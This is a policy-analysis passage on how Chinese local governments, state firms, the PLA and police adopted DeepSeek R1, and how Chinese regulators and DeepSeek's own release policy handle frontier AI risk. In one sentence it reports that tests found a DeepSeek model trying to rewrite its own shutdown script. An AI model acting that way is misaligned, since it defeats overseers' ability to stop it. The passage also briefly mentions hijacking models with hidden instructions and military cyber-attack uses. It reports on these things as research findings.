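On 10 February, three weeks after R1's release, a Shenzhen newspaper reported that the city's Longgang district had installed the model on its government network. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) repeated that the district was the first government body in Shenzhen to do so. On 16 February, Shenzhen launched R1 services for all its agencies, and Shenzhen Government Online's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) called it the first city in Guangdong Province to do this. By the next day Guangzhou, the provincial capital, had also deployed R1, a move the state newspaper China Daily described as "pioneering".

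China Daily counted at least eight cities with DeepSeek in their services by 17 February, according to *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025). By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek, according to Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). "Fully deployed" could mean a chatbot on one website or a tool that thousands of civil servants used every day.

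Guangzhou put the model on its government extranet, a private network that it shares with selected outside users. A local copy like this can run without sending residents' questions to DeepSeek, but it has no filter unless the city builds one.

Guangzhou's officials hoped that residents would find policy information more easily and that staff would process documents faster. The city also reported that waiting times on its complaints hotline had fallen by 43% and that the system sent 97% of calls to the right place. But the city had added other new technology to the hotline along with DeepSeek, and R1 was only four weeks old, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

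The northeastern province of Liaoning connected DeepSeek to its 12345 hotline, the main channel for residents' complaints, to sort call records and draft answers to common questions. Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025) reported that the hotline was expected at launch to organise its data 20 times as fast as people could. According to the magazine Sixth Tone, Shenzhen's Futian district claimed that its "AI public servants" had raised accuracy in sorting public requests from 70% to 95% and allowed staff to produce a labour arbitration document in one second.

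Some cities gave the model riskier work than complaints lines, where a mistake usually wastes somebody's time. Guiyang, in the southwest, used it in an emergency dispatch system that could recommend first aid. Liu Ning, a senior city official, said this could help save lives. Wrong advice could also endanger lives, and R1 was weak on short factual questions. Changsha planned to use its version for fire hazards and public safety incidents. Global Times' *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025) reported that by late February hospitals were trying DeepSeek for preliminary diagnosis.

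City leaders also wanted officials to consult DeepSeek when making decisions. An Wei, the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou in central China, told senior staff to "make full use of AI to support decision-making, analysis and problem-solving". The party's local research department handed out a training manual that presented AI as "an adviser and assistant". The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had never been urged to use a specific model in this way.

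### State companies, ports and universities

*China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (Global Times, 2025) reports that more than 20 companies owned by the central government had brought DeepSeek into their operations by 24 February, in energy, telecommunications, cars, finance and construction. *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li, 2025) reports that the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC had finished private deployments, which they combined with their own language models. Asia Times adds two nuclear power companies, which said they had linked their AI models to R1.

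Several universities added R1 to their teaching systems when the spring semester began. China's three major ports had adopted DeepSeek or planned to, according to TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025). One of them, Ningbo-Zhoushan, said it was using the model to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 works only with text, so other software must have processed the images. The port's claim is a reason to be careful with announcements from this period, since organisations had an incentive to mention DeepSeek even where its model did a small part of the work.

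### What Beijing ordered and what cities chose

The central government encouraged the use of AI in general. In 2024, several of its departments suggested using AI in "smart cities", and its "AI+" initiative called for AI across the economy. Asia Times links the state companies' adoption of DeepSeek to that initiative. The premier's work report of March 2025 was the first to mention large AI models, and in it the government promised to support their "extensive application".

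None of this required anyone to choose DeepSeek. Thome found that by late March the central government had not announced whether it would itself adopt the model. Thome describes the annual political meetings that month as a signal to deploy DeepSeek nationwide, but the passages quoted from the work report are about large models in general.

The dates also suggest that cities moved first. By the day Liang met Xi, Longgang, Shenzhen and Guangzhou had all deployed R1, and An Wei had given his instructions. The meeting can't have started the rush to adopt R1, but it may have persuaded more cautious cities to follow.

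The simplest reason state bodies adopted R1 so quickly is that it was good, free and Chinese. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that the best earlier models were foreign-controlled or closed, so state bodies that used them faced high costs or political risk. R1 avoided both problems, and a city could run it on its own network.

Career incentives probably also encouraged adoption. Chinese local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and adopting DeepSeek was a quick way to show that they were carrying out a national priority. *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance*, a Jamestown Foundation article, reports that a district party official in Shaanxi Province said whoever made good use of this "new hoe" would "seize the initiative". The competing claims to be first in Guangdong fit this explanation. Hesitating might make a city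 look backward, and if its project failed, dozens of other cities had made the same choice.

Three days after An's instructions, officials in Laibin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, were told to "apply artificial intelligence to assist in decision-making, analysis and problem-solving". In English translation, this is almost exactly what An had said. One city may have copied the other, or both may have used a phrase already in circulation.

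These incentives reward announcing a deployment more than using it, so the 72 deployments may include some that few people ever used. The same thing had happened with data centres. Thome writes that after Beijing launched a plan in 2022 to spread computing across the country, companies including an MSG maker and a textile manufacturer announced more than 500 data centres in two years, and many of those built now stand idle.

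On 24 February, experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged caution, warning of inaccurate answers, data leaks and security flaws. They wanted governments to check first whether they needed AI services and could afford them, and to set up strict oversight. Many cities had already adopted such services by then. The central authorities issued guidelines on government use of AI models in October.

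### What the military asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wanted this kind of technology before R1 existed. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which are public notices inviting companies to offer something a military unit wants to buy. Many of them were for AI that would help with command, surveillance and targeting. R1 gave the PLA a strong Chinese model that contractors could build on without paying for it.

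Three groups of researchers have since looked for DeepSeek's name in the PLA's purchasing records, and their totals are hard to compare.

- Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, counted over 150 references by late May 2025. Some documents contained several, so the number of documents was lower.
- Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of separate documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models.
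- Reuters, in an investigation that The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025, saw a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek. Only one referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival model.

Even the largest of these is small for a purchasing platform that Cheung and Lau say posts around 25,000 notices a day. The comparison with Qwen is more informative, and Haver also found many more references to DeepSeek than to other Chinese models. Public documents from 2025 suggest that DeepSeek was the military's preferred model.

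Some of the requests are quite specific. McFaul and Bresnick describe several from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises later ones from the joint House report.

| Date of request | What the military wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber range that used DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | McFaul and Bresnick |
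| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips, for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A system for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Four Chinese model families, including DeepSeek, for writing software on a network without internet access | IANS |
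| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors' decisions | IANS |
| July 2026 | A cyber range with DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | IANS |

A cyber range is a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The two requests for a cyber range use the same phrases, so they may belong to a single project. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack".

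In the May 2025 request, a Chinese military laboratory wanted to run a model called DeepSeek-70B on American chips that US law barred the laboratory from buying. The model was presumably the distilled version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

### What a tender can show

A tender shows what a unit wanted on a certain date, but not that a company delivered the system, that it worked or that soldiers used it. The House committees had an interest in finding a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but identified none. A patent is even weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent a design that nobody builds. The records can also understate military use, because the military keeps the details of its most advanced weapons secret and probably buys its most sensitive systems without a public notice.

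Companies' claims about military use need the most caution. TRS, a Chinese data company, said it had used R1 to build a model for simulating wars and international crises, and had supplied the military with a DeepSeek-based tool for analysing public information. Haver thinks the PLA probably uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, largely because of TRS's claims, but warns that such contractors have reason to exaggerate. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that could perform support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour and was "powered by DeepSeek". Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built.

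Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the result. Ordinary simulation software probably did most of the calculation, because the claimed rate is more than 200 scenarios a second and a reasoning model usually needs at least several seconds to work through one problem.

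A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The tenders and patents don't establish that the support was willing, because a military contractor can build a product on the model's weights without telling DeepSeek, but the US government may have other evidence.

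It is also doubtful that the military gained much from R1 in particular. In an October 2024 notice, the PLA had already asked for models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a later Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Without R1, the PLA would probably have used a slightly worse model, at least for a few months.

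### The police

Police forces also tried DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau found articles in Chinese policing journals about using it to combine case records, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Other articles proposed linking it to video surveillance so that police could anticipate trouble. As at the port, R1 would have needed other software to recognise faces or vehicles.

Most of these projects were pilots. Cheung and Lau say that police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents, but the book they cite came out in 2024, before R1. The journal articles are better evidence of what police academics hoped for than of what officers did. Those hopes are still worrying, because a model that can summarise thousands of messages or case files would make surveillance cheaper for a police force that still relies heavily on manpower.

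### Doubts inside the military

Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought that R1 was too large for small drones and robots. They preferred what Cheung and Lau call "the more compact V3 variant", but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so some part of that description must be wrong. The experts may have tested a smaller version.

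Defence institutes also reported unpredictable delays, results they could not reproduce when the network was under strain, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Others worried that an enemy could manipulate an open model. Another concern was that officers might follow automated reasoning that nobody could inspect, making it hard to say who was accountable for a killing.

Supporters of wide adoption responded by proposing technical controls, including identity checks for users and hidden watermarks for tracing a model's output. These controls might help against spies and leaks, but they would not stop the model from selecting the wrong target.

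It is unclear how much influence the doubters had. They published their concerns in conference papers and journals, and the requests for DeepSeek continued. Some of the institutions that raised concerns also supported using the model if it passed military tests and people kept control.

### Support in 2026

The military was still asking for DeepSeek in July 2026, but by then the notices that the House committees described often named it beside Qwen or other Chinese models. This suggests that DeepSeek had become one of several good suppliers, which would fit the progress of its Chinese rivals. But the committees chose which notices to describe, so this is weaker evidence than a full count. It is unclear how many of the 72 local governments still used DeepSeek.

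The central government continued to defend DeepSeek. On 20 October, the day after the US ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies became public, China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the ban as discrimination against Chinese companies. The commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to China's interests (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

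By then, Beijing's interest extended beyond DeepSeek. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Whatever the motive, such a restriction would reduce frontier AI risk from open weights, but it would not help with R1, whose weights are already public.

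### Who was responsible for the model's risks

In the cities, responsibility for everyday mistakes was fairly clear. Guangzhou's data administration ran the city's hotline system and could correct it if a complaint went to the wrong department. Shenzhen said it had tested the model rigorously before using it and that a professional team would remain available around the clock.

That job was much narrower than being responsible for frontier AI risk. A city can test whether a chatbot gives the right opening hours without learning whether the same model could help someone with a pathogen. If Shenzhen had found a serious danger, it could only have kept R1 off its own network. The officials quoted in Chinese newspapers in February and March talked about efficiency, better service and industrial growth. None of them appears to have had a duty to assess how people could misuse R1, and their superiors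 were more likely to blame them for adopting AI slowly than for missing such a danger.

The PLA's stated principle, set out in its official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, is that AI may advise but a human commander must make the final decision and answer for it. A keyword search of the newspaper in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) found 45 articles expressing this view in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The search can't show whether officers believe the principle or follow it.

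The principle also depends on commanders who can tell good advice from bad, and Lim points out that Xi's purges have removed many of the most experienced ones. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, and the sixth had never commanded troops in the field.

Even a capable commander is responsible only for how the PLA uses a model in war, so nobody in that chain of command has to consider what criminals or foreign hackers could do with the same weights. The military has a reason to test some dangerous abilities, since a unit that orders a cyber range for "intelligent attack" will want to know how well DeepSeek can break into computers. But it would probably treat a high score as a reason to buy the model rather than to warn anyone about it.

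## China: which bodies could restrain DeepSeek

While local governments and the military were adopting DeepSeek, other Chinese authorities had the means to restrain it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, vets chatbots that serve the public. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened its investors. Since October 2026, companies have also had to register some AI technology with the commerce ministry before exporting it. These powers mostly protect political control and national secrets. No rule in force in January 2025 appears to have required anyone to test R1 for its ability to help with a weapon before DeepSeek published the weights.

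### What the CAC checks

Under rules from 2023, a company must file with the CAC if its public AI service could shape opinion or mobilise people, as DeepSeek's chatbot clearly could. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, the filing includes a safety self-assessment, a list of filtered keywords, sets of test questions and the company's rules for labelling training data. A company that only uses somebody else's filed model through an interface has a simpler registration process.

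When R1 came out, the detailed requirements were in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek's Beijing research company helped draft the standard, as did Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry.

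The standard lists 31 risks, and a company needs a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Type of risk | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

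The whole set must contain at least 2,000 questions, so companies have some freedom in choosing the rest. For a model to pass, at least 90% of its sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, along with 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to talk about China at all.

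Companies run many of these tests themselves, but specialised CAC teams have also carried out audits. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the teams focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions. It counts 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

The list has no separate entry for frontier AI risk. Its political category includes the promotion of terrorism and anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so an examiner could probably mark a model down for giving bomb-making instructions. But this only tests refusals, so a model that could design a pathogen would pass if it reliably declined to. The list also does not cover whether people could lose control of a model.

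The standard does more to prevent the misuse of personal data. It requires that users have a convenient way to keep their messages out of training, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

### Whether the filing reaches open weights

The standard applies to companies that provide AI-generated content to the public through an interface. Publishing R1's weights on Hugging Face doesn't fit that description, so DeepSeek apparently didn't need the CAC's approval to do it. The rules do cover a Chinese company that downloads the weights and opens a public chatbot, but not someone who runs a copy at home, in China or anywhere else.

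Rules also cover models that run on a user's own device. The provider must include a safety module that checks answers against keywords, and must update it when the device goes online. This could work for a phone maker that installs a model at the factory, but not for R1's weights, because users can run them without the module.

The filing can still affect the weights indirectly. The 90% pass rate applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so a company cannot rely entirely on an outer filter and has to train some of the restrictions into the model. Every copy of the weights keeps those restrictions, which probably helps explain why Chinese models can give slanted answers on computers with no connection to China.

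In DeepSeek's own tests, about 75% of R1's answers to plain questions were safe without the filter, which gives a rough idea of how demanding the pass rate is. But DeepSeek used different questions and a different list of harms, so this doesn't show that R1 would have failed the official test.

### The October 2025 guidelines for government

On 10 October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* for officials. The guidelines encourage adoption and list 13 uses, from answering residents' questions and drafting documents to predicting market risks and helping the police find precedents. They also invite departments to experiment with AI agents.

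Much of the rest is about preventing waste and mistakes. Departments should avoid "digital formalism", which includes blindly pursuing technological leadership, duplicating projects, leaving systems unmanaged after launch, and forcing staff to use tools that don't help. They should treat a model as an assistant, warn users of its limits and check its output for hallucinations. They must keep state secrets out of unclassified models.

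The guidelines also restrict who can build a system. Provinces may run models centrally for the governments below them, and cities should follow their province's plan. Counties and lower levels should, in principle, use the systems of the government above them instead of building their own.

The guidelines don't mention DeepSeek, but they read like a response to the rush of early 2025. Longgang, the first Shenzhen district to install R1, did so six days before the city launched its own service. A district has the same rank as a county, so Longgang would now normally have to wait for Shenzhen's system and share it. The warning about technological leadership fits those months too, when several governments were announcing that they had been first. The guidelines also repeat much of the advice that experts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had given almost eight months earlier.

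Some of the riskier projects remain acceptable. Guiyang's emergency dispatch system, which can recommend first aid, is close to one of the 13 encouraged uses. Beijing's city government launched a chatbot in March 2025 to help businesses register and fill in forms, which is also close to an encouraged use. Thome says officials presented it as an "AI civil servant". Under the guidelines, cities like these should test a model before launch and monitor it afterwards.

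For common tasks such as answering questions, departments should use only models that companies have filed with the CAC. The filing therefore has some influence over downloaded weights, at least in government offices, because a city that installs its own copy of R1 has to consider whether the model has been filed.

The guidelines call themselves a "basic reference" and set no penalties. Local officials would still find them hard to ignore, because superiors can enforce them and because the guidelines draw on existing party rules against formalism. Their safety measures protect the government's own systems, for example from leaks and from attackers who try to hijack a model with hidden instructions. They do not cover criminal use of the same weights.

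### Does China swing between promotion and control?

The Carnegie Endowment argues that the Chinese state both promotes and restricts AI companies because its leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong.

In 2021, for example, the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Regulators were cracking down on technology companies at the time. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made Chinese AI look backward, and growth that year was only 3.1%. In April 2023, the CAC proposed requiring AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and output, which no developer of language models could do. Companies and scholars objected, and the final version in July was milder.

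Until R1, the strength of China's economy and its leaders' confidence in technology had mostly risen and fallen together. That changed in early 2025, when R1 restored the leaders' confidence but investment in Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower in the first quarter than a year before. Carnegie thought this combination made policy unusually hard to predict, though it saw early signs of tighter control.

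Some of what happened to DeepSeek fits this account. Reports of restrictions on its staff and investors appeared within two months of R1's release. In 2026, after Chinese models had gained users abroad, the government proposed export controls.

The timing fits poorly with the idea of a swing, however. Local governments were still rushing to install DeepSeek's models in March 2025, when the reports about its staff appeared. Carnegie could explain this by saying that its two factors now pull in opposite directions, but that would make the theory hard to test, because almost any mixture of promotion and control would fit it.

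Carnegie also counts as control the new rules on labelling AI-generated content, which regulators adopted in mid-March 2025 and which took effect that September. National rules usually take longer than two months to write, so R1 probably didn't cause them. Content rules also differ from travel restrictions, which keep engineers' knowledge in China but don't limit what a chatbot may tell people.

A simpler explanation is that different officials had different jobs. City leaders wanted to look modern, Zhejiang's officials had a valuable company to protect, and the CAC kept policing content. Carnegie's cycle describes the national mood well but is less useful for predicting which of these officials would act on a particular danger.

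### Passports and investors

The Decoder reports in *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* that DeepSeek employees who work on its models must hand in their passports and can no longer travel abroad freely. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Officials in Zhejiang were also screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. Carnegie says the provincial authorities had reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting the company's staff.

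The official reason for holding the passports is that the employees might know state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reports that other private AI companies had similar arrangements by May 2026. Some employers presented these arrangements as company policy and others as government guidance. According to the Australian Computer Society, the authorities reportedly choose people for the importance of their work and not only their seniority. The number of people on the list does not seem to be publicly known.

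These travel limits are the clearest sign that the Chinese state can influence DeepSeek without publishing a rule. They also show that it was worried about losing secrets. DeepSeek had already released R1's weights and a paper explaining the training method, so those secrets were presumably about later models or practical know-how that the paper left out. Keeping engineers in China may prevent rivals from hiring them, but it does not stop people from misusing a model that is already public.

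### Promises, a framework and a network

Chinese institutions did write about frontier AI risk in this period, mostly in documents that no regulator enforces.

In December 2024, a few weeks before R1's release, Chinese AI companies announced safety commitments. Carnegie counts sixteen companies and finds the commitments very similar to those that developers from around the world made at the Seoul AI summit that May. DeepSeek was reportedly among the signatories. If so, it had a stated safety policy when it released R1, but no public body could penalise it for failing to follow it.

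In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, Chinese standards bodies working under the CAC's guidance published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses loss of control, the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and the spread of risks through open models. It is the closest of these documents to the concerns R1 raised among researchers, but it is voluntary.

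China's nearest equivalent to Britain's AI Security Institute is the Chinese AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China to foreign safety institutes. It started work on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Carnegie considers its claim to strong government support credible, but like the British institute, it has no power to make DeepSeek submit a model or delay a release.

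The Chinese and American governments went a little further in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The channel might help after an accident with a Chinese model, but only if somebody in China knew about the accident and had to report it.

### The export controls of October 2026

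On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The additions are still a draft, and the public could comment until 15 November. But the official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), immediately required companies to register with MOFCOM before selling or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

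The proposal is the first of these Chinese measures to deal directly with the release of weights. It also addresses a frontier AI risk. The ministry wants to ban exports of technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and to restrict technology for AI that finds software flaws. Its spokesperson told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools against critical systems, and that AI must always remain under human control.

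Other parts of the draft are about protecting Chinese assets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a proposed ban on exporting models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and controls on the design of advanced AI chips.

A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV gave three thresholds for large models, which *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports. Here they are beside R1:

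| Threshold | R1 |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | About 3.4 × 10^24, or 3% of the threshold |
| More than 2 trillion parameters | 671 billion, or about a third |
| Among the ten most capable models in the world | Possibly, in January 2025 |

The compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, so R1 would have fallen far below it. The capability threshold could have covered R1 on the day of its release, however much compute its training had used. The AI Act has no automatic test of that kind. But the capability threshold would have stopped applying to R1 once ten better models existed, even though R1 would have been no safer.

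The proposal doesn't cover R1 because the ministries exclude technology that is already public. Future open releases would get a nearly automatic licence, which the CCTV-linked account summed up as "immediate reporting and export". Foreign customers could use even a restricted model through DeepSeek's app or API, because the ministry doesn't count that as exporting technology.

A policy aimed at frontier AI risk would do the reverse, because weights are harder to control. The ministry's distinction makes more sense as trade policy, since it lets Chinese companies win foreign users while the state keeps a record of what leaves the country.

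The registration form also covers little that would help anyone judge how dangerous a model is. According to MOFCOM, it mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. DeepSeek would probably struggle to name a recipient, since anyone may download the file.

The CCTV-linked account reported that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. The speed suggests that officials checked paperwork, though they could have relied on earlier tests. They haven't mentioned any.

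### DeepSeek's own committee

The most detailed Chinese rules on frontier AI risk that apply to DeepSeek are its own. On 3 December 2026, the company published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (Liu, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, reports that the policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

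DeepSeek will approve the hosted service and the weights separately. It will test any model it plans to publish without the service's outer safeguards. For each danger, it then puts the model in one of three tiers:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes its ordinary safety evaluation.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need a further analysis against "red lines", along with strict safeguards and approval.
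- L3 models match or exceed the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish them only if tests show a comfortable margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

DeepSeek's internal ethics committee, which has at least seven members, must approve the release of weights in the upper two tiers. Its members come from teams such as management, safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, not from a government regulation.

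This is a real improvement on January 2025, and testing without the filter is the right way to assess an open-weight model. The filter can make a large difference. About a week earlier, Concordia had found in tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

The weak point is the bottom tier, L1. DeepSeek measures a model's danger against what is already public, on the reasonable view that one more model of the same strength adds little. But DeepSeek often publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, so each release can raise the threshold at which the next one gets extra scrutiny. If the strongest public model were already dangerous, a slightly weaker one would still start in L1, where only the ordinary evaluation could prevent its release.

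R1 would probably have only just qualified as L2. On METR's tasks, it scored slightly above V3, a strong open model, and well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An L2 classification would have required DeepSeek to compare R1 with the red lines before releasing the weights. DeepSeek might well have released them anyway, given R1's performance on cyberattacks, but someone would have had to look at the biology results first.

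Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's committee consists mainly of its own staff, and the policy does not make them answer to anyone outside the company.

### Can the state's power make up for the missing duty?

One view is that these details matter little, because the Chinese government can restrain any company whenever it wants. Past cases support this view. In 2020 the authorities stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling its shares at the last minute. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. DeepSeek could tell Italy's regulator that Italian users were not its concern, but it could hardly have given Beijing a similar answer. If the leadership had wanted to keep R1's weights private, an informal instruction would probably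 have been enough.

On this view, the party leadership is responsible for managing every risk, including this one. It has also acknowledged the risk. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and Xi later warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented dangers.

The other view starts from the bodies that would have to do the work.

| Measure | Date | Binding? | Who enforces it | Main concern |
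|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of public AI services | From 2023 | Yes | CAC | Political and other harmful content |
| Company safety commitments | December 2024 | No | The signatories | Frontier AI risk, among others |
| Travel limits | Reported March 2025 | In practice | DeepSeek, the state or both | Secrets |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Yes | CAC, with other regulators | Fake content |
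| Safety framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Nobody | Many risks, including frontier AI risk |
| Guidelines for government | October 2025 | As guidance to officials | Higher levels of government | Waste, errors and leaks |
| Export registration | October 2026 | Yes | Commerce ministry | Technology transfer and some misuse |
| DeepSeek's release policy | December 2026 | Only inside the company | Its ethics committee | Frontier AI risk |

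The bodies with binding powers mostly deal with content, secrets and exports. The documents that give the most weight to frontier AI risk are voluntary. The commerce ministry's concern about malicious code is a partial exception, but it applies to exports, not to the use of models within China.

The second view describes R1's release better. China's leaders had real power, but they could use it only after somebody reported a danger, and no official is known to have had the job of looking for one. A leader would also have had to phone before DeepSeek published the weights on 20 January. Officials answered to their superiors, and the public had no independent court or freely elected parliament in which to hold them to account if they missed something serious.

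By late 2026, China had most of what it would need to give a public body this duty. Companies already have to register before they export listed technologies, the CAC audits models, and Concordia has tested DeepSeek's models in detail. The commerce ministry could ask for the results of such tests on its registration form and refuse the automatic licence when they are bad, but it has not announced any plan to do so.
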